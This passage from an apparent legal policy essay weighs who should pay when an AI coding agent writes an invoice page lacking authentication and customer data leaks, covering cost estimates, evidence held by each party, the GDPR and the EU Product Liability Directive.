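Hiring a security professional to check each page for €500 would cost €500,000, far more than the €200,000 the leaks cost. A model could review every page for less than €1,000 in total, but only an office that knew it needed a review would ask for one. Suppose the provider instead spends €50,000 once to make its agent ask who may open each file and then test the answer. If this prevents 80% of the leaks, it saves €160,000, and the provider's cost stays about the same even if a million offices use the agent. Under current law the provider bears none of the cost of the leaks, so it would need another reason to spend the money, such as protecting its reputation.

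These numbers are a reason to make the provider responsible for preventing common flaws, and the research on prompts partly supports this. SecureForge's improved instructions prevented many flaws with little effort, but they didn't prevent missing authentication, which is close to the invoice page's problem. To prevent that problem, the provider would need the agent to ask the worker who should be able to open each invoice, and only the worker could answer correctly. If the agent had asked and the worker had replied that anyone could open any invoice, the employer should pay.

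The evidence about what happened is also divided among the parties:

| Party | What it could prove | What it probably couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | What the page's code does, and what the worker kept | Why the agent wrote it that way |
| Model provider | What the worker asked for, and whether the agent gave a warning, if it kept the conversation | Who opened which invoice |
| Hosting company | Which addresses visitors requested, if it kept its logs | Which visitors were entitled to see the files |

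The GDPR puts the burden of proof on the employer, who has the code but may not understand it. A record of which tests the agent ran and what the worker asked for would help. The Product Liability Directive addresses the same imbalance more directly. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut this. These rules don't help after a leak, because the directive doesn't compensate people for leaks.

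A reasonable division would leave the employer liable to its customers, who shouldn't have to find out which model wrote a page before they can claim. The employer could then recover some of the cost from the provider if the provider knew its model often produced that flaw, and the agent had neither asked about the rule nor warned that it was missing. The directive already allows a similar claim between companies that are liable for the same injury. To extend this to leaks, lawmakers would have to decide how often a model must repeat a mistake before its maker should have known, and the provider's own test results would be the best evidence. The arrangement would also do little for someone who runs a downloaded open-weight model at home, because its maker has no record of the conversation and can't change the copy.
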